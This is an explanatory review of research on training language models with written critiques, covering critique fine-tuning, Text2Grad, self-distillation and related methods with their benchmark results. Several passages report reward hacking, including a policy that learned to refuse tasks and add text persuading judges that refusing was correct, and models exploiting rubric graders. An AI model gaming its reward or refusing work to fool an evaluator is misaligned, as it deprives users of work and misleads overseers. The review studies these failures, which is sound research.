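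The team also added the parts of the method one at a time and measured Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score over all eight benchmarks. Removing the drift penalty raised GRPO's score from 41.2 to 42.7. Training on a random critique-guided revision raised it to 43.3, and preferring correct revisions raised it to 44.0. Policy shaping, which changes how training weights the revisions, gave the largest gain, raising the score to 47.1. The weighting isn't enough by itself, because the correctness-only version also used it and reached only 44.6.

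Other checks suggest that critiques have to be accurate but, at least for mathematics problems with checkable answers, needn't be expensive. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions made training unstable and lowered performance. Tripling the length of the critiques lowered the average slightly, from 47.1 to 46.0. Replacing GPT-4o with a specialised 7-billion-parameter critic gave an average of 48.0. Qwen3-8B scored 68.1 when it criticised its own attempts and 68.3 when GPT-4o criticised them.

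Zhang and colleagues also tried an older method, plain fine-tuning on correct revisions. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.5 when fine-tuned this way and 54.8 when fine-tuned on correct first attempts. On the out-of-distribution tests, the scores were 55.9 and 51.2. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the overall gap was under a point. Correct revisions can be better training data than correct first attempts, but GRPO without critiques beat both kinds of fine-tuning on both models.

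### Asking for an answer that deserves praise

Imitation learning from language feedback uses a critique to revise an answer, then discards the critique. Tayal and colleagues note that later methods keep the critique in the prompt during training. The model can then learn how critiques relate to answers.

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, call their version ALT. It minimises

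loss = −log P(answer | problem, feedback) + β × drift − α × variety

where the vertical bar means "given". Drift measures how far the model has moved from the starting model, variety measures how spread out its outputs are, and β and α set how much each counts. In each round, the model writes answers, a scorer attaches feedback, and training makes each answer more probable when its own feedback comes before it. From the second round on, the prompt already contains the feedback that the developers want, such as "nontoxic". Both the answer and its link to the feedback reach the weights.

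ALT's main experiments used very short feedback. A reward model scored each summary of a Reddit post, and the team converted the score into one of five labels, from "Excellent" to "Horrible". This allows a clean comparison with Quark, an earlier method that also sorts answers into five bands but marks each band with a new token that means nothing to the model at the start of training. The labels carry no more information than the tokens, so ALT's advantage should come from using words that the model already understands.

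With GPT-4 as judge, ALT's summaries won 50% of comparisons with those of a model trained by PPO, while Quark's won 36%. ALT used about 19,000 training prompts and PPO used 116,000. In an out-of-distribution test on news articles, ALT won 48% and Quark won 40%, though that test had only 100 articles.

ALT also made GPT-2 less toxic than Quark did. The most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.082 on average with ALT and 0.148 with Quark. On story prompts, which neither method had trained on, the scores were 0.113 and 0.193. However, the outside service that scored toxicity had changed. Rescoring Quark on the original prompts lowered its result from 0.196 to 0.148, but its reported score on stories stayed the same. If nobody rescored the stories, part of ALT's advantage on them may come from the change in the scoring service.

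None of this shows that detailed comments help, since each label only stands for a score. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues let GPT-3.5-Turbo comment freely on summaries, training with those comments did not improve the model. The trained model's summaries won 51% of comparisons with those of the starting model and 33% with those of a model trained with PPO. The team suspects that the comments were too unreliable, because GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary.

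Luo and colleagues had more success with free-form comments. Their feedback-conditional policy maximises

average of log P(answer | problem, comment)

over answers that the starting model wrote and comments that those answers received. Wrong answers stay in the data, each with its criticism. The comments came from GPT-5-nano, which also gave every answer a numerical score. The team used those scores to train a GRPO model for comparison, so both methods learned from the same judge.

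After this first stage, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.8% on five mathematics benchmarks. It had started at 27.0%, and fine-tuning on correct answers alone reached 30.4%.

An online stage then let the model learn from its own attempts at earning praise. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The training program draws a positive comment from a pool and puts it in the prompt.
2. The model writes answers meant to deserve that comment.
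3. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh comment on each answer.
4. Training makes each answer more probable given the comment it actually received.

If the model answers x = 14/3 when prompted for an "accurate and clear" solution, GPT-5-nano criticises its handling of the bracket. Training then pairs x = 14/3 with that criticism, so the model can learn that such answers don't receive praise.

The online stage raised the average to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. On IFEval, the out-of-distribution test of how well a model follows instructions, the online stage reached 39.0% and GRPO 38.5%, up from 36.8% before training. The same judge supplied both the critiques and the numerical scores, so this is a fair test of whether training on critiques works better than training on scores. It worked about as well, which matters where a trustworthy score is hard to define, but the result doesn't support the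 idea that richer feedback generalises better.

The model had learned what the comments meant. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it got 68.5% right when the prompt contained strong praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. Every prompt at test time still includes a positive comment, but the comment gives no information about how to solve the particular problem, so the model is working nearly unaided.

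The quality of the comments made some difference. In a separate comparison, comments in the style of a professional reviewer gave 35.3%, and vaguer comments in the style of an ordinary user gave 32.8%. When positive comments mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, received more such comments, and then wrote even shorter answers. The team had to remove comments about length to stop this.

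### Learning to write the critique

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, train the model as a critic and then test it as a problem solver. The training objective is to maximise

log P(critique | problem, attempt)

In the algebra example, the model reads the equation and the attempt ending in x = 14/3, then learns to write the critique, which is the sentence about the bracket. Training adjusts the weights to make that critique more likely, while the attempt is only part of the prompt. At test time, the model answers a new problem without writing a critique. Luo and colleagues compare this training to learning to predict the result of an action, whereas their own method starts with the desired result and finds an action that would produce it.

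The training data consisted of 50,000 questions from educational websites, with existing answers of mixed quality. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged 56% of the answers correct. In the best comparison, other copies of the models learned to imitate answers that GPT-4o wrote to the same questions. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating GPT-4o's answers | Imitating GPT-4o's critiques |
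|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Those are large gains for 50,000 examples, especially since Wang and colleagues found mistakes in about 20% of the 50 critiques they sampled. They also ruled out some simple explanations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when the critiques were about as long as ordinary answers. It scored 52.0 with critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini and 55.1 with critiques of its own attempts.

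The comparison may still overstate the advantage of critiques. SFT on GPT-4o's answers made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse, which suggests that the training setup suited it badly. The models made a single pass through data with one answer per question. Hou and colleagues got much more from SFT by using many answers per problem, and Ren and colleagues did so by training for longer, so it's uncertain whether critiques would beat SFT at its best.

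A critique can also contain a correct solution. A model that learns to write "It should read 3x − 6 = 12" is trained on the correct step as well as the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two, so the result can't be attributed to critical thinking alone.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on broader tests, from 31.0 to 39.4 on GPQA, from 37.4 to 40.4 on TheoremQA and from 39.3 to 47.5 on MMLU-Pro. These gains are weaker evidence of OOD generalisation than they look, because only about 65% of the training questions were mathematical and the rest covered physics, chemistry, business and other subjects. On these benchmarks, the team compared the model with other published models, not with SFT on the same questions.

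The team did include SFT models in its tests of instruction following and general conversation, which are further from the training task. On IFEval, the critique-trained model scored 33.5% and the best SFT model 32.8%, a negligible difference. On MT-Bench, which grades replies to general requests, the critique-trained model scored 6.49 against 5.41. This gain is more impressive, since the model was trained only to write critiques.

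Two later papers used critique fine-tuning as a baseline and got much weaker results. Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,000 mathematics problems, less than a tenth of the original number. Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 32.0 to 34.8 across eight benchmarks, slightly ahead of SFT at 33.0 but well behind GRPO at 41.2. Qwen3-8B rose from 53.2 to 54.2, behind SFT at 56.3, and fell from 50.3 to 48.6 on the three out-of-distribution tests. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline carefully than their own method, but a drop on new subjects is still a bad sign for a method meant to help models generalise.

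When Luo and colleagues used critique fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B on brief comments from GPT-5-nano, the model's average mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They conclude that the method needs detailed, high-quality critiques. This would make sense if the method works partly by teaching solutions. A detailed critique may contain most of a worked solution, while a comment such as "Correct and clear" only gives the model practice in writing short verdicts.

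## Turning written critiques back into rewards

Another way to use critiques is to improve the reward and leave the rest of reinforcement learning unchanged. The policy still writes answers and receives numerical rewards, without reading any critiques, but the rewards come from a model that has learned from written feedback. The critiques can teach the reward model which parts of an answer to reward, or how to judge more like the expert who wrote them.

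### Scoring an answer by its parts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, use critiques to give different parts of an answer different rewards.

The method has three stages. First, GPT-4o reasons step by step about an answer and writes a one-paragraph critique. It then quotes the spans, or short runs of words, that the critique praises or faults. For summaries, it quotes up to two good spans and two poor ones. A program looks up each quotation in the answer to find the tokens it covers.

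The team then fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on these examples to read an answer and write a critique followed by a list of spans. The fine-tuned model replaces GPT-4o as the reward model.

Finally, the policy generates new answers and the reward model marks the good and poor spans in them. Each token scores +1 in a good span, −1 in a poor span and 0 anywhere else, and PPO updates the policy using those scores.

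Suppose someone asks why the Moon has phases, and the model answers: "The Moon orbits the Earth about once a month. As it moves, we see different amounts of its sunlit half. The dark part is in the Earth's shadow." The last sentence is a common mistake.

A judge might give this answer 6 out of 10. If the model's other attempts averaged 7, GRPO would make every word of this answer less likely, including the two correct sentences. A critique would be more specific: "The second sentence gives the right cause, but the dark part is simply turned away from the Sun." Text2Grad might convert that critique into the scores in the last column.

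| Words | One score | Scores by span |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon orbits the Earth about once a month. | 6/10 | 0 |
| As it moves, we see | 6/10 | 0 |
| different amounts of its sunlit half. | 6/10 | +1 per token |
| The dark part is | 6/10 | 0 |
| in the Earth's shadow. | 6/10 | −1 per token |

The update is less local than the table suggests, because PPO also holds each token partly responsible for what comes after it. Leaving out the critic network and the drift penalty, and using a typical discount of 0.95,

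credit for a token = its own score + 0.95 × the next score + 0.95² × the one after that + …

If each word is one token, "different" gets about +3.1. But "half", the last word of the good span, gets about −1.9, because the mistake begins five words later. PPO's critic can remove some of this misplaced penalty by subtracting the credit it predicted.

### What Text2Grad gained

The team tested three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts from the collection that Scheurer and colleagues built, writing short Python programs, and answering general questions. The main baseline was PPO with one numerical reward per answer, and another was imitation learning from language feedback. ROUGE-L measures overlap with summaries written by people, the Python column gives the average over four test sets, and AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a language model to judge answers to general questions.

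| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Python (% solved) | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 | 6.87 |
| Imitation from language feedback | 0.259 | 62.3 | 30.1 | 7.08 |
| PPO, one number | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 | 7.43 |
| Text2Grad, spans without critiques | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 | 7.49 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 | 7.58 |

Text2Grad scored higher than PPO in every column of the results table, and each training step took only about 10% longer. The size of its lead varied. On a stricter version of the Python test MBPP, Text2Grad solved 61.6% of problems and PPO 55.8%, but on a stricter version of HumanEval the gap was 0.6 points. The test problems came from different collections than the training problems, so the gains transferred to new problems of the same kind.

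In the version without critiques, GPT-4o marked the spans without first reasoning or writing an explanation. On Python and AlpacaEval, this did worse than giving each answer a single number. Dividing up the reward therefore isn't enough, because the marks also have to be good. The policy never sees the critiques, so writing them must help by improving the marks.

Scoring more of the text didn't help either. When the team labelled tokens one by one, about 70% received a score, including many function words, and ROUGE-L was 0.196, about where the model started. With span scores based on human feedback, ROUGE-L reached 0.286, nearly as high as with span scores based on GPT-4o's critiques.

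For summaries and general questions, some of Text2Grad's gain over PPO may come from having GPT-4o as a teacher, because its reward model learned from GPT-4o while PPO's learned from preference pairs. A fairer baseline would have GPT-4o write the same critique and then give the whole answer a single score.

The marks were also noisy. On general questions, GPT-4o agreed with only 46% of the reward model's "poor" marks, and the reward model found 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. On Python the figures were 84% and 71%. Some of the mismatches are probably harmless, since human checkers accepted 82% of the annotations they sampled on general questions. But a policy can exploit errors in a noisy reward, and Wang and colleagues didn't test for that.

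### Work that has no answer key

Exploitation matters most for work such as stories and research plans, where no program can check the answer. The reward there is a proxy for the judgement the developer wants. A policy over-optimises the proxy when further training raises the proxy score but makes the work worse.

To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. The warning sign is a rise in the first score while the second falls. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't produce this pattern, because its bias raises every score equally and leaves the trend unchanged.

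Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider the case where experts can judge the work well but can't possibly read the 100,000 or so outputs that a training run may produce. Their basic loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy against a proxy reward model.
2. Have the expert grade a small sample of outputs at intervals, and stop when the expert's scores fall.
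3. Collect the expert's written critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then resume training.

They tried it on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for a proposed AI alignment research project. For both tasks, the proxy was based on the same model as the policy. They used a stronger model in place of a human expert: Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

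Ye and Benton measure success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score with the method − starting score) ÷ (score from training directly on the expert's grades − starting score)

The expert assigned all of these scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. Training directly on its grades raised story scores by 39 points and plan scores by 18, so recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points on stories or 6 on plans. Recovering 100% means matching the results of training directly on the expert's grades.

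There were two ways to update the proxy. An in-context update changed only the proxy's prompt, usually by adding a rubric written from ten of the expert's graded examples. Fine-tuning changed the proxy's weights, training it to write the expert's critique and then give the score. The savings in the table are relative to having the expert grade every output.

| Proxy | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
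|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading instructions, no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| In-context updates | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The in-context result for Haiku is less impressive when compared with the first row, because Haiku already graded plans fairly well from the instructions alone and the rubrics added nothing. The rubrics did help with the stories, but performance barely rose after the first update. Putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the prompt mostly failed. The exception was a separate set of examples for each story prompt, which also recovered about 35%.

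Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed thousands of critiques. With too few examples, Qwen's grades agreed less with the expert's than they had before fine-tuning. The smallest version that worked for stories began with 3,000 graded outputs and added 1,500 at each update, which is far fewer than 100,000 but still a lot for a human expert to read.

Fresh critiques were important. Ye and Benton restarted the story training from scratch with proxies from different rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one based only on the original model's stories did not. A policy makes new kinds of mistakes as it trains, and a proxy built without examples of those mistakes grades them badly.

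The paper's best evidence that critiques contain useful information that scores leave out comes from two more tests, both on stories. In one, the proxy learned only the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, and the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps after every update. In the other, the proxy learned from the critiques with the scores removed, and it did as well as a proxy trained on both with the same amount of data.

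But the score-only proxy produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, so the advantage could come from the expert's critiques or just from reasoning before grading. Each method also had only one or two runs, and the test story prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts.

### A judge trained on ratings

A judge can improve a good deal without learning from critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained to rate arguments about philosophy, AI safety and similar subjects. Its training data came from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains 951 critiques of argumentative texts. The judge grades these critiques, and its training signal is experts' ratings of them, which come with few comments.

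One text in the collection is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The experts gave a rating at or near zero to a critique that located an "ought" in the first premise, because that premise only reports a belief. They gave a rating at or near the maximum to a critique that located the hidden "ought" in the second premise. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength.

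The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to score critiques with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. On critiques it hadn't seen, they measured how often it misordered two critiques of the same text, giving more weight to pairs that the expert rated far apart. Across five ways of splitting the data, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training on only 262 critiques reduced it to 0.053.

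Much of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques written by language models. On one split, the original model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model scored none of them that high. The trained model may have learned to recognise a style. Cooper and colleagues warn that surface features can predict the ratings, because model-written critiques in their collection are disproportionately weak and the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. The gains persisted when the team had the critiques reworded, which rules out simple memorising of phrases, but length and other cues could persist too.

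So a capable model can learn a lot about judging arguments from a few hundred ratings. But nobody has yet trained a policy against this judge, and its developers expect reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) to be a major challenge. The score-only proxy in Ye and Benton's experiment also agreed much better with the expert after each update, but then failed within 200 steps.

### Whether critiques make a reward harder to exploit

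Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, separate the two explanations that Ye and Benton do not distinguish. They trained small judges to imitate a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies against the small judges. Policies exploited the judges that gave only a score, whatever their size, and rubrics written by the strong judge didn't prevent this. Policies also exploited judges that reasoned before scoring but had not been trained on the strong judge's reasoning. Only judges trained on that written reasoning produced policies that the strong judge rated highly.

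This suggests that the content of an expert's reasoning matters, as well as thinking first. It also shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to its behavior in training. A score-only judge with rubrics and a reasoning judge agreed with the strong judge almost equally well (89.7 and 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet behaved very differently in training.

When Liu and colleagues read the best policy's answers, they found that it had learned to fool the strong judge too. It declined to do the task and added text meant to convince a judge that declining was correct. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public creative-writing benchmark. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on that benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

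That result makes Ye and Benton's 100% harder to interpret. Claude Opus both wrote the critiques and measured the final quality, so a policy that had learned to get high grades from Claude Opus would look the same as one that had learned to write better stories. Grades from people or from an unrelated model would help tell them apart.

Rubrics have a related problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a rubric-based grader. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the grader that three stronger judges all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

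Even the strong grader didn't solve the problem, because it could only apply the criteria it had. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A critic reading the latest answers could have pointed this out, which is an argument for collecting new critiques during training instead of keeping the criteria set at the start.

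Critique-informed rewards seem harder to exploit than rewards learned from scores alone, but mostly in that exploiting them takes longer or needs a cleverer trick. An expert still has to look at the work from time to time.

### What the numbers leave out

Text2Grad keeps the location of a mistake but loses most of the rest of the critique. It also has trouble with omissions, since a program can't mark words that aren't there. In one example, GPT-4o's critique faults a summary for omitting a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected, but the spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Penalising those phrases might make room for the missing point, but the scores don't identify it.

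A list of key points handles omissions better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use one to train judges that compare two answers. Such a judge can easily pick the right answer for bad reasons, because a guess is right half the time. One earlier method, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), rewards the judge for writing critiques that resemble human ones. EnGRICH instead learns from human critiques which points a good critique should cover, then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect:

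critique score = 2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

With three points matched and two missing, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. If one of the two is incorrect instead of missing, the score falls to 6/9, or about 0.67. The score adds to the judge's reward only when the judge has picked the right answer. If all the judge's attempts at a comparison fail, it sees the labelled list for one of them and tries again, so the written feedback is still used where a number would be useless. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples had human critiques, and the resulting judges beat those trained with the other methods on seven benchmarks. However, Li and colleagues tested only the judges, not policies trained against them.

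Ye and Benton's proxy keeps more of each critique than Text2Grad does, because it learns to write critiques. But the policy still receives only the score, so it has to generate "turned away from the Sun" itself before a reward can reinforce those words.

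## Using feedback to correct individual tokens

In self-distillation from feedback, the model makes an attempt, and a copy of the model then reads that attempt with the feedback in its prompt and computes a new probability for every token. Training moves the original model, which doesn't see the feedback, towards the copy's probabilities. If the feedback makes a better word more likely at some point in the attempt, the original model becomes more likely to use that word there, without first having to produce it itself.

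Researchers call the original model the student and the copy the self-teacher. The two have the same or nearly the same weights and differ mainly in their input. The self-teacher does not generate any new text.

### Re-scoring an attempt

In this example, the attempt is again "3x − 2 = 12, so 3x = 14, so x = 14/3", and the feedback is "The 3 multiplies everything inside the bracket." The table gives invented probabilities for the token after "3x −".

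| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (what the model wrote) | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +1.25 |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability with feedback to its probability without it. Training uses this number as the token's advantage, so it lowers the probability of "2" and raises that of "6" at this position. The feedback hardly changes the probabilities of "3x" and "−", so their log ratios are close to zero and training has little effect on them.

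Under GRPO, with one success in eight attempts, every token in this attempt would get the same advantage of −0.38, including those in the two sound steps at the end. GRPO also adjusts only the tokens the model wrote, so it could discourage "2" but couldn't identify "6" as the replacement.

The feedback didn't mention 6, so the model had to infer it. Relying on the model to do this is both the method's appeal and its main weakness. If a model is given the sentence about brackets and still predicts a 2, the log ratio is zero and the model learns nothing.

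### SDPO

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It minimises

loss = sum over positions of KL(student, teacher)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(student, teacher) = sum over possible tokens of student's probability × log(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

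In the example, the position after "3x −" contributes 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.2 × 1.25, or about 0.82. A position where the feedback doesn't change the probabilities contributes zero. The training program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets, because otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore feedback.

The feedback comes from the environment's output, such as a program's error message and the input that caused it, and from a correct attempt at the same problem from the same group, if there is one. In a small demonstration, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function to return the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The log ratios were near zero for most of the function and large where the range had to change.

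SDPO takes little more time than GRPO, because processing an attempt is much faster than generating one. On coding problems, training eventually broke down when the teacher was simply the latest version of the student, and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. With a teacher frozen at the start of training, accuracy reached 48.8%, and teachers that changed slowly did slightly better.

The first tests covered undergraduate science questions and calls to software tools. These environments returned only whether an attempt was right or wrong, so a correct solution from another attempt served as the feedback. The table shows the best accuracy (%) on held-out questions within five hours of training, alongside the result for the stronger of two GRPO versions.

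| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Hübotter and colleagues report an overall average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Without Olmo's chemistry result, that lead shrinks from 3.6 points to about 1. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. On one chemistry question, SDPO's model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while GRPO's model wrote 5,549, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong.

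The main test with written feedback used 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. GRPO raised its score to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. However, the model was scored on the same 131 problems it trained on, and only some of the automatic tests for each problem were new, so this result is about learning known problems faster. Neither method helped on three benchmarks unrelated to the training, where the average fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

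### What made the difference

Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses feedback and corrects each position separately. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the log ratios over each attempt and gave every token that average. This version still beat GRPO, so feedback helped even when reduced to one number per attempt. Correcting each position separately helped more, and correcting the 100 most likely tokens at each position helped most.

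They also varied what they put in the teacher's prompt. After 60 training steps, the student's accuracy was 39.9% with the environment's output alone, 42.6% with a correct solution alone and 48.3% with both. Error messages added nearly six points when a correct solution was also available, but alone they did no better than GRPO. Including the failed attempt too lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher tended to stick to it.

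SDPO needs a fairly capable model. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Mixing the two kinds of advantage helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

SDPO can also learn from a problem before any attempt at it has succeeded, which GRPO can't. The team picked nine contest problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts, and trained a separate copy of the model on each one. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts by the untrained model and 35.6% for a long conversation with the same feedback. The teacher's accuracy at the start was zero on most of these problems and a set of slightly easier ones. Apparently it could still identify which tokens were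 mistakes, and many small corrections added up to a solution.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used a version of this mechanism to train its Composer 2.5 model. It inserted a short hint at the point in a long attempt where the model could have done better, then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities it produced with the hint. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that this matters most in long attempts, where a final score is least informative. Cursor also used ordinary reinforcement learning during training, so the model's overall quality doesn't measure what the hints added.

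### Learning from the second attempt or from the critique

Song and colleagues use feedback in two other ways, and both keep the reward. The first, RLTF-SD, learns from the second attempt that the model writes after reading a critique. It adjusts the probability of that second attempt given only the original problem, using

advantage = reward of the second attempt − mean reward of the first attempts

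Suppose one of eight first attempts is right and all eight second attempts are right. Comparing the second attempts with each other would give each an advantage of zero, even though the critiques worked. Comparing them with the first attempts gives each an advantage of +0.875. RLTF-SD applies this same advantage to every token in a second attempt, so it is less precise than SDPO and closer to imitating revisions.

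The model wrote the second attempt with help from the critique, which complicates training on it. The textbook remedy is to weight each attempt by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This is correct on average but very unstable. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Song and colleagues dropped the weights and accepted some bias, and the model learned better than it did with them.

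The second method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique while ordinary RL continues:

objective = reward from both attempts + λ × log P(critique | problem, attempt)

where λ sets how much the prediction counts. Critique fine-tuning has the same second term but no reward. Every token of the critique supplies a correction, though it corrects the model's criticism and improves its answers only indirectly. Song and colleagues argue that when successes are rare, rewards train only a narrow part of what the model represents internally, and that predicting critiques trains more of it. Their proof covers a simplified model early in training.

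The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the critiques. The scores below are for first attempts without feedback. They are percentages, except in the last two rows, where a model graded the writing out of 10.

| Test | Starting model | GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
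| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (many kinds of writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains on puzzles are very large, and the critiques seem to have broken habits such as declaring every problem impossible. But the test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles. On mathematics, where the training and test problems came from different collections, the lead over GRPO was 2 to 8 points. WritingBench comes closest to testing new kinds of task, because the model had trained only on stories. GRPO with critiques and second attempts scored 6.29 there, while RLTF-SD scored 0.42 higher and RLTF-FM 0.10 higher.

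RLTF-SD did worse when a bare "correct" or "incorrect" replaced the critiques, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of that content was probably knowledge that the much larger critic had and the student lacked, and GRPO had no access to it.

Because RLTF-FM trains a model to predict critiques, the model can also criticise its own answers after training. Using these critiques to revise its answers raised scores further on logic puzzles and mathematics, but the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

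### When a better teacher makes the student worse

SDPO assumes that a student improves by moving towards a better teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that this can fail. Their counterexample has three possible answers, one excellent, one mediocre and one bad. The probabilities below are invented, but they produce the same failure. The last two columns show how fast each probability changes in an idealised, very small step at the start of training, under SDPO's loss and under the loss of their own method, DistIL.

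| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change, SDPO | Change, DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | +0.32 | +0.55 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.71 | −0.55 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.39 | 0 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.675 and the student's is 0.4, yet SDPO's step lowers the student's reward slightly. The large log ratio for the mediocre answer dominates the update. Most of the probability that the mediocre answer loses goes to the bad answer rather than the excellent one, because the bad answer was already three times as likely under the student. Similarly, in the algebra example, the tokens other than 2 and 6 would become more likely even though the feedback left their probability unchanged.

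If the teacher stayed fixed, repeated steps would still bring the student's probabilities to the teacher's, so the loss of reward in this example would be temporary. In real training, the teacher and the feedback keep changing, so the student isn't guaranteed to recover the lost reward.

DistIL replaces SDPO's loss with cross-entropy:

loss at each position = −(sum over possible tokens of teacher's probability × log student's probability)

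Under this loss, a small idealised step changes each token's probability in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. The student therefore moves straight towards the teacher, and its expected reward rises whenever the teacher's expected reward is higher than its own. The proof assumes that the model can represent the change and that the text leading up to each token stays the same, which is only roughly true in practice.

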